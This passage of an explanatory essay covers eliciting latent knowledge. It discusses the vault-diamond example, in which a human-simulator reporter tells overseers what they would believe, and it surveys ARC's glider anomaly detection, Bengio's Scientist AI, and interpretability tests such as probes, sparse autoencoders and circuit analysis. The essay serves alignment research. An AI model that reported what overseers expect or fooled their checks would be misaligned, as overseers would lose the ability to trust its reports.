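| Clumsy tampering | Thief tapes a photo over the lens | Gone | Gone |
| Undetectable tampering | Diamond on its stand | Gone | In the vault |

People can label only the first three scenes, where the two reporters agree. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the other reporter because it reproduces those mistakes. A system that relied on the human simulator would again choose plans that fool people.

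Better labels can expose some bad reporters but not all. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. One person secretly exploits flaw 9 and labels the scene, while a second person, who sees only the video and the actions, checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the second person would get this scene wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks all 100 flaws would get it right. That reporter would fail only on attacks that no person could think of, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through an unknown physical effect.

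AI assistants could teach people about more kinds of attack. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this teaching would always keep up with what a network learns, because training may find some knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. People could instead adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model might have no variable for a diamond, so they could use it to label only the readings.

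### Why a different ontology makes translation harder

What the translator has to do depends on which variables the predictor uses to represent the world. Suppose a person's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag", while the predictor has a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The translator can then search the points for the diamond and report which region contains it.

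If the predictor represents only atoms, the translator also needs a rule for recognising a diamond among them. If the predictor represents only physical fields, the translator must first recognise the atoms. The human simulator stays the same length in both cases, because it needs only the actions, the video and a model of a person. Suppose that model takes 10 million bits to describe and each layer of translation takes 3 million. A training method that penalises complexity would then favour the translator with three layers, but the simulator with four.

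Christiano and colleagues admit that physics can't have endless layers. They worry more about messy networks, whose internal variables may not match any concept a person would recognise.

They also consider other ways to penalise the human simulator:

- Penalise computation. The simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. This is one of the more promising ideas, but it requires training questions that are hard enough for the saving to matter.
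- Penalise the use of variables that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the theft takes place, whereas the simulator seems to need the whole video. But suppose a thief first makes the camera show the diamond permanently and only then decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is now settled before the facts are, so a reporter can save time by answering "in the vault" straight away.
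- Penalise reporters that work with many predictors. The simulator works with any predictor that produces a video, while the translator is specific to one. A simulator could get round this by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers for all the others. The check is cheap if the predictor has a short description, as a huge Game of Life grid does.
- Compare answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only where people can see it, it is probably a simulator.

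Christiano and colleagues conclude that such penalties make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed, but still possible. They reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so some of these methods might still work on the networks people actually build.

### Finding the glider in a predictor

ARC, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, later tried to identify a latent variable by the correlation it explains. In its glider example, scientists have a simulator that reproduces the readings of sensors A and B. When B fires 100 steps after A, they want to know whether a glider caused this.

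A crude first calculation treats every cell as independent. If 10% of cells are alive at the start, it gives about 5% alive one step later and about 0.75% a step after that. It makes the two sensors independent, so it predicts that the pattern will appear on only 0.0001% of timesteps.

The scientists then add a chain of events in which the starting grid happens to contain the five cells of a glider, nothing blocks the glider's path, and it sets off A and then B. ARC puts the chance of the starting grid containing those five cells at about 0.004% per cell. Adding this chain raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is still less than half the true rate of 0.01% but accounts for much of the correlation.

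The scientists can also use this explanation to test any new pair of firings. They can check in the simulator whether the five cells appeared and whether their path stayed clear, without anyone having to label a glider. In the vault, overseers would ask why the camera usually shows a diamond when one is there, then check whether the same explanation covers a new video, since tampering would produce the picture for a different reason.

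But there may be several explanations. Suppose 0.01% of the correlation comes from acorns, another pattern of cells, which spread out and reach both sensors. ARC proposes to search for any explanation that captures at least 99.9% of the correlation in training but doesn't cover the new case. If there is one, the scientists mark the case as possibly not a glider. An explanation that leaves out acorns still captures 99.99%, so this rule correctly marks firings caused by acorns.

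But the rule also marks real gliders when they come from a glider gun, a pattern that emits a stream of them, because the scientists' explanation covers only gliders that were in the starting grid. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever made it, but isn't sure this will work.

A second difficulty is that almost every case has some rare feature. Suppose a cell is alive in the new case but in only 0.05% of the training cases. An explanation that applies only when that cell is dead would still capture about 99.95% of the correlation, but it wouldn't cover the new case, so the rule would mark almost every case. ARC hopes to define explanations in a way that ignores conditions the argument doesn't need.

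If that works but the search for the latest common cause fails, the method would still be useful for detecting anomalies. The vault's owners would know that something unusual was happening, but not whether they still had the diamond.

### Interpretations that make every answer true

A reporter that uses the predictor's latents can still give them the wrong meanings. In effect, it maps words to parts of the network. Training corrects this mapping only when it contradicts one of the teacher's answers, and many wrong mappings are consistent with all of them.

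Suppose the predictor has three yes-or-no latents. Together they have eight possible states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to define "the diamond is in the vault". If the training scenes cover four of those states, the teacher's answers settle the definition for only those four, and 2⁴ = 16 definitions fit every answer. With 20 latents there are 1,048,576 states, and even a million labelled scenes, all in different states, would leave 48,576 states unlabelled.

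This is Newman's objection applied to a network instead of the world. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem generalizes the point, because it implies that any consistent set of sentences in ordinary formal logic is true under some interpretation. If the network contains enough parts to refer to, a reporter could work out what the teacher would say and then build a dictionary that makes it true.

One reply is that training favours simple dictionaries, and that accidental matches fail as the teacher labels more varied scenes. This probably rules out most of the sixteen definitions. It doesn't help if one latent records whether the diamond is there and another records whether the camera will show it. The two definitions are equally simple and may agree in every scene the teacher can label.

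A reporter that builds a new dictionary for each scene seems a smaller danger. It has to predict the teacher's answer, as the human simulator does, and then do extra work, so a penalty on computation would favour the human simulator. The argument is mainly useful for showing that it isn't enough for the reporter to use the predictor's latents, because it also has to use the right ones.

Another reply is to train the reporter on answers from researchers who have studied particular parts of the network and worked out what they do. The network's structure and the effects of changing its latents would then constrain the dictionary. The researchers could also follow the network through training. If a group of neurons first appears when the data begin to include cats, that is some evidence about what it represents. The reporter would still copy the researchers' mistakes, and researchers can explain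 only a small part of a large network's behaviour.

### Latents that are sentences from the start

Translation would be unnecessary if a system's latents already had names. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop a design of this kind, called Scientist AI. As Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, every variable that people can ask about is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Given a sentence y and some context x, the system returns an estimate

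Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D),

where D is the training data and P₀ is a prior that favours short explanations. The context might be the vault's action sequence, and y might be "the diamond is in the vault".

In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a program first rewrites the data, because most text is not reliably true. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record of who said it, where and when. A tweet that the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that someone tweeted this, and "Hello!" becomes the true statement that somebody said hello. People can then ask separately whether a claim is true, which the direct translator answers, and whether someone would make it, which the human simulator answers.

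Outside science and mathematics, few facts would be available for training. The design therefore requires that, when explaining why someone wrote X, the system always consider "X is true" as a possible cause. A component called the Explainer proposes other causes, such as the writer's motives. The system estimates how probable these possible causes are and averages over them.

Suppose three authors write that a compound dissolves in water. Before reading them, the system gives the claim a probability of 50%. Each author has an 80% chance of writing it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If they work independently, the probability rises to 98.5%. If two of them copied the third, it rises only to 80%, which is one reason to record sources.

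The best argument for the design is that a single fact can explain many records. If the compound dissolves, that explains the laboratory measurements, the textbooks, their translations and the complaints of people whose samples washed away. An odd interpretation of the sentence might fit some of these records, but it would usually conflict with others. The system would then have to describe the exceptions separately, and its prior penalises the extra length.

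The system would also gain nothing in training by misleading people, because its score depends only on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data and the prior, not on what happens after someone reads an answer. By contrast, training that rewards answers people like can teach a system to flatter them.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, adds that incomplete honesty may be enough. He argues that with enough data and computation, the system's confident answers would be trustworthy, even though it might still fail to report something it could have deduced. A safety check that allows an action only when the system is confident that the risk is low would block the action if the system didn't know enough to be confident. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio would ask whether its probability lies in a particular range, such as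 90% to 95%. The prior and the data determine the answer.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with a similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper's example is a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if a safety check wrongly approved 100 replies to each. If each of those 10,000 errors independently had a 1% chance of happening, the probability of them all happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

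The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it also doesn't prove that C and R are small. The illustration also leaves out errors with a shared cause. If "harm" had acquired the wrong meaning inside the system, that one fault could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic fault would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare.

### Do the words keep their meaning?

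Suppose that, inside the system, "the diamond is in the vault" has come to mean "nobody will ever find evidence that the diamond is missing". This meaning and the ordinary one agree when there is no theft and when a theft is eventually discovered, even if that happens years later, when a false screen in front of the camera tears. They differ only for thefts that nobody ever discovers, which no record mentions, so the choice between the meanings has to rest on something other than the records, mainly the prior.

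Bengio and colleagues expect a divergent meaning to take longer to describe. If it needed 20 more bits, a prior that halves with each extra bit would make the ordinary meaning about a million times more probable. That would be a strong answer if the ordinary meaning is shorter. But most of the system's data record what people wrote, so the system already needs a detailed model of what people notice, and it could reuse that model to describe the divergent meaning with few extra bits. And if its hidden layers represent the world very differently from how people do, the real diamond might be harder to specify than people's beliefs about it. The penalty on complexity in ELK failed for the same reason.

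Asking for a range of probabilities doesn't solve this problem. The prior and the data may put a sentence's probability between 90% and 95%, but that is the probability of whatever the sentence means in the model.

Bengio and colleagues list adequate semantics as an assumption that researchers should test. They also require the system to assign probability to several readings of an ambiguous sentence, so that a dangerous reading raises the estimated risk. This precaution is sensible, but it protects people only if the system considers the correct reading.

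After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked him which part of the programme might prove hardest. He answered that the meanings of latents might drift, which he thought shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule out. He suggested checking those meanings against an ordinary language model's use of the same words. That would catch a system that confused diamonds with eggs, but it would be much less likely to catch the substitution in the vault, because ordinary language models also learned from people who write about thefts only after discovering them.

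The doubt is much smaller for statements that nobody has checked but somebody could. Whether a new compound dissolves in water is closely related to thousands of measurements on other compounds, and a different meaning of "dissolves" would have to fit all of them. The doubt is more serious for hidden intentions and undetectable tampering, which are among the things overseers most want to ask about.

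### Concepts without names

The design allows sentences of any length, including mathematics and code, so nearly any concept has some description. A description can also identify something by its role. The glider scientists could refer to "whatever usually makes B fire 100 steps after A" without knowing about the five cells, but only because they had already noticed the pattern.

A neural network may rely on patterns that nobody has noticed and that have no short description. Forcing all its reasoning through a few readable sentences would probably make its predictions worse. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by letting the network also answer directly, without the Explainer. They argue that the rewritten data keep all the information in the original text, so the system could in principle predict text as well as an ordinary language model. But if the network can answer directly, its hidden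 layers could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, and they acknowledge that this leaves ELK only partly solved.

A missing word can also make a true answer misleading. Until the nineteenth century, people used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without knowing they were different. Suppose the vault contained jadeite at that time, and a plan would turn it into nephrite. If the owner asked whether the jade would still be there, the correct answer would be "yes", even if only jadeite had the property the owner cared about.

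A system could add a warning whenever its answer depends on a distinction that people don't yet make. But as the system learned more things that people didn't know, more of its answers would need the warning. Its overseers would then have to either approve plans they didn't fully understand or give up many useful ones.

### Experiments so far

The evidence for these proposals is still almost entirely theoretical. Christiano and colleagues tested theirs against imagined cases, and ARC worked through the glider example by hand, using a program whose rules it already knew. A network with trillions of parameters would need an automatic method.

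The July 2026 paper on Scientist AI reports no experiments. It states what the program that rewrites the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources. LawZero plans to use them to train and evaluate the main components at scale. There seem to be no published results yet from a trained predictor of this kind.

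Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to test whether words keep their meaning. Researchers could ask about a claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could rephrase or translate a question, look for contradictions, and ask for facts in subjects where the training data contained only people's claims. They could also start with an existing language model and train it further on rewritten data, which would be cheaper than building one from scratch.

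A system could pass the tests of rephrasing, translation and contradiction while using the divergent meaning of "the diamond is in the vault", because that meaning is also consistent. To detect this, researchers would need cases where they know the truth but the training data do not show it. They could create such cases in a simulated vault by leaving some thefts out of every record, then ask the system about plans that lead to similar thefts.

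## How can overseers test a variable against the world?

Overseers can test a system's variables without relying on what the system reports about them. They can look inside the system, change what they find there, and compare it with their own measurements. These tests rule out different mistakes, and a variable can pass several of them without standing for anything real.

Suppose a neural network had done Le Verrier's work on Mercury and had come to contain a variable for the mass of Vulcan.

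| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | Result for Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| Read the variable from the network's activity | The information is missing | Pass |
| Change the variable and watch the output | The network doesn't use it | Pass |
| Retrain and look for it again | It was an accident of one training run | Probably a pass |
| Predict something new | It only fits the old data | Fail |
| Measure the thing with a separate instrument | It exists only in the model | Fail |

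The first three tests show whether the variable is part of the network's model, and only the last two compare that model with the world.

### Is the information there, and does the system use it?

A probe is a small model that reads a quantity from a network's activity. The linear readouts that recovered the probabilities of hidden states were probes. Researchers have also used probes on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although its training included no human games.

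Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activity. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the directions met the conditions that defined them in 99% of test cases for the pieces on the board, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for quantities that the chess engine Stockfish calculates. Ten labelled positions were often enough to find the direction for a piece.

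A probe can find information in a network even if the network doesn't use it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections. A probe could recover this information perfectly from the neuron, yet the model would behave exactly as before.

Probes can also miss errors in how a variable changes over time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state of a pole on a cart but added noise to its predictions of the next state. The planner's reward fell, but the probes still had a perfect R² of 1. Latent rollout consistency did reveal the failure.

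Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by changing the variable and seeing how the network's behavior changes. When Schut and colleagues pushed AlphaZero's activity along the direction for a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. The gains were larger for directions that had done better on the test positions. This resembles Hacking's argument that people can believe in what they can use as a tool, but here the tool is the network's representation, not the thing it represents. Researchers could just as easily manipulate a variable for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist, so this test can't show that a variable stands for something real.

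The result of a test also depends on how overseers change the variable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed the preference by 1% or less. Their activity hardly varied between questions, so although the model relied on it to answer, there was no sign that it carried information about any particular city.

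Yavuz then tried riddles with two steps. In one, the model has to get from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was Simba into the riddle, and the model switched from Scar to Simba. The same method reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while copying random neurons never did. Copying values from an unrelated riddle also greatly weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups that shared no neurons could each reverse the preference, so the variable could be found in more than one group.

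### Many explanations for one network

A stricter test compares the network with an algorithm it might be following. Suppose the algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If someone copies the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the algorithm gives 81. Researchers look for something in the network that they can copy between the same two sums to make the network answer 81 as well. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

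Two papers from 2025 showed that more than one explanation can pass tests like this one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to calculate XOR, the rule that governed the lamp with two switches. With only two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to check its parts exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that calculated XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network with perfect interchange accuracy.

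Most of these explanations contradict one another. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that a more demanding task allows fewer rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

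The second paper, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), proves that under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm matches any network that solves the same task, if the translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. This is a causal form of Newman's objection, because the swaps must also produce the right results.

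Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such translations. Their test sentences introduced two people, one of whom then gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The translations reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models, whose weights were random.

One reply is to allow only linear translations. These matched the networks less well before training, and the match improved roughly as the networks learned the task. But the 2026 paper on parasite features shows that a linear translation can also invent a variable. The following toy network shows how, using the carry example.

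Suppose the network's activity includes two numbers. The first, c, is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second, s, is normally 0, but setting it to 1 raises the answer by ten and setting it to −1 lowers it by ten. A search for the carry variable might select u = c + s and leave w = c − s unchanged.

For 27 + 64, both u and w are 1. For 18 + 11, u is −1. Copying that u into the first sum while keeping w at 1 gives

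c = (u + w)/2 = 0 and s = (u − w)/2 = −1,

so the answer falls from 91 to 81. That is what a real carry variable would do, although the network never uses c to set s.

*Parasite Features* reports a similar pair of directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets 99.1% of these sums right. When the researchers deleted both directions, it still got 98.8% right, about the same as after deleting two random directions. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so the directions may still play a part in addition. But the researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten. In another model, they linked the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb, so that "the woman" made "are" more likely. Nobody would mistake that link for a rule of English, but a researcher could more easily mistake a direction for a carry variable, because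 they would hope to find one.

Another reply is to judge an explanation by what it predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that not every such match is explanatory. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child has learned a general rule, the rule should also work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that doesn't carry over to arrows describes only the original examples.

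Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control what the network does. For an overseer, that depends on whether the rival explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. XOR has only four basic inputs, so there is little room for their predictions to differ. But two explanations of the vault's predictor could make the same predictions for every tested scene and different ones for a new kind of theft.

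Later work suggests that rival explanations also exist in large language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, which is a more serious problem than having several descriptions of one mechanism. The level of detail also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary within one task.

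### Does the variable return after retraining?

The tests so far start with a variable that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for candidates without being told what to look for. It approximates the first network's activity, a long list of numbers x, as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each zⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. Training makes the approximation accurate while keeping most of the zⱼ at zero for any one piece of text. The researcher then tries to name a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

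A natural check is to repeat training from different random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for a layer of Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared between runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's figure could come from the model, the number of features or the matching method, so neither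 figure is a general rate.

The unstable features were less important to the network, since removing four times as many of them damaged its predictions less than removing the stable ones. But they were more than noise, because together the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the network's activity as those from another. The same ambiguity arose with the two pairs of abilities behind exam scores. An overseer could rely on the region but not on the label of any one direction in it.

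A feature that appears in every run may still not be one the network uses, because every run could share the same bias. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activity they built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common, so autoencoders could easily miss a variable that tracks a rare hazard.

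Korznikov and colleagues used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random values. On a test of how easily another model could interpret their features, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to the language model's output, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore don't guarantee that an autoencoder has learned the right features.

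A feature with a clear description may reflect only the input text and nothing that the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. They scored each feature by having a language model describe the text that activated it and then use the description to recognise further examples. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. But the random networks' features tended to respond to one word or fragment at every layer, whereas the trained networks' features became less tied to particular words in deeper layers.

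All of this retrains the autoencoder but not the network under study. Retraining the network would be a better test of whether a concept comes from the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes such a test on networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks consistently used the same general algorithm, but their particular representations differed between training runs.

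### New conditions and new instruments

Testing under a new condition can expose an explanation that fits only the examples used to find it. For instance, a real variable for who gave the object to whom should work for any names. But when Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a translation on sentences with names absent from its training, its accuracy was low.

Testing a variable on new examples isn't enough if every plausible explanation predicts that it will pass. Setting Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities to zero also reduced the preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions, although the neurons seemed to carry no information about the cities. The riddle neurons worked on rephrasings of the same riddle but had much weaker effects on other riddles. The most useful tests are ones where rival explanations predict different results, such as replacing the neurons' values instead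 of setting them to zero.

These tests still compare the network's output with an answer key or with an algorithm. If the variable is supposed to represent something in the world, the best check is to build an instrument that detects the thing by another route. Galle's telescope did this for Neptune, and another discovery soon made it possible to check the planet's mass. In October 1846, 17 days after Galle's observation, William Lassell found Neptune's moon Triton. A moon's orbit gives the mass of its planet without any reference to Uranus:

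M = 4π²a³ / (GT²),

where a is the radius of the orbit, T is the time the moon takes to complete it, and G is the gravitational constant. By modern measurements, Triton orbits at about 355,000 km every 5.88 days, so Neptune's mass is about 17 times the Earth's, less than half of Le Verrier's estimate.

Overseers could sometimes test an AI system's hidden variable by measuring it independently. If MIST-WM stacked real cubes, someone could check the masses in its latent state with scales, as long as nobody had calibrated the scales to match the robot's estimates. If a statistical method reports a hidden cause behind two genes, biologists could look for it by measuring some of the genes that the analysis left out.

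### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

People can build an instrument only if they have some idea of what to measure. Schut and colleagues tried to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero that people did not already have, and then teach them to four grandmasters.

The players first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it. These are the scores from the 2023 version, converted from percentages:

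| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The total rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. That is a substantial gain for players who were already among the best in the world, but the sample is small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The seemingly wasteful detour helps White because the pawn on h6 exposes Black's king, so White can later sacrifice a queen and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved to h6. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn was clever. Their score on the concept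 rose from none of four puzzles to two of four.

The players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but they may not have understood its concepts. They could have improved just by noticing that AlphaZero often plays quiet preparatory moves and choosing more of them. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated puzzles would help separate such general lessons from the concepts. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else.

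The explanation of the bishop move is better evidence than the score, because someone who knows that the idea depends on a weakness at h6 can say when it will fail. In a harder test, players would invent positions where the concept applies and nearly identical ones where it doesn't. Researchers could then check whether AlphaZero's activity along the concept's direction changes as the players expect. If it does, the players and AlphaZero at least classify those positions the same way.

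Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because anyone can check a plan by playing on from the position and seeing who wins. The researchers kept only concepts they had managed to teach to another AI system, but an overseer can't leave out hazards that are hard to teach.

### New words for a model's concepts

Naming a concept might let people ask about it directly. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained each word on examples of a concept, such as flattery or incorrect answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Using the word in a prompt then made the model produce text with that quality.

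Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what the words meant. It described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a definition, they put it in the prompt and measured whether it had the intended effect on the model. This is a sensible test of the definition's effect on the model, but it doesn't test whether a person would understand the definition. Some definitions contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have similar effects on the model.

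The method also needs examples of the concept, which people can supply for flattery. For a variable that nobody has named, researchers could collect the texts that activate it and train a word on those, but they would still have to work out what the texts have in common. They could test whether a person understands the word by asking for new examples and checking whether those activate the variable. Even if they did, the person and the model might share a concept that matches nothing in the world, as Le Verrier and his readers shared the concept of Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

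### Variables that nobody can check

Overseers cannot independently check some variables. The clearest case is an event that left nothing to measure outside the system's own sensors, such as a theft that the camera missed and nobody ever discovered.

A variable may also concern something that still exists but that no available instrument can detect. Or the instrument may exist, but nobody knows to use it because the concept is too complicated to teach. Both obstacles may be temporary, so overseers can keep the raw records and return to them when they have a better instrument or explanation.

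Until then, they can test the variable in cases where they do know the answer. If a probe for the diamond is right in all of 300 independent scenes, its error rate in scenes of the same kind is probably below 1% (with an error rate of 1%, it would get all 300 right about 5% of the time). This is useful assurance against ordinary thefts, but it gives no such limit for kinds of theft that were absent from the 300 scenes, which an intelligent thief would look for.

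Overseers can catch some mistakes by training a second probe from different starting values and looking more closely at scenes where the two disagree. But both probes may have learned to report what the camera will show. A scale under the diamond's stand would be more informative, provided the predictor and the probes had never received its readings. Any theft that the scale detected and the camera missed would show whether the probes were tracking the diamond or the camera image. The only thefts overseers couldn't check would be those that both instruments missed, such as one in which the thief left a fake of the same weight.
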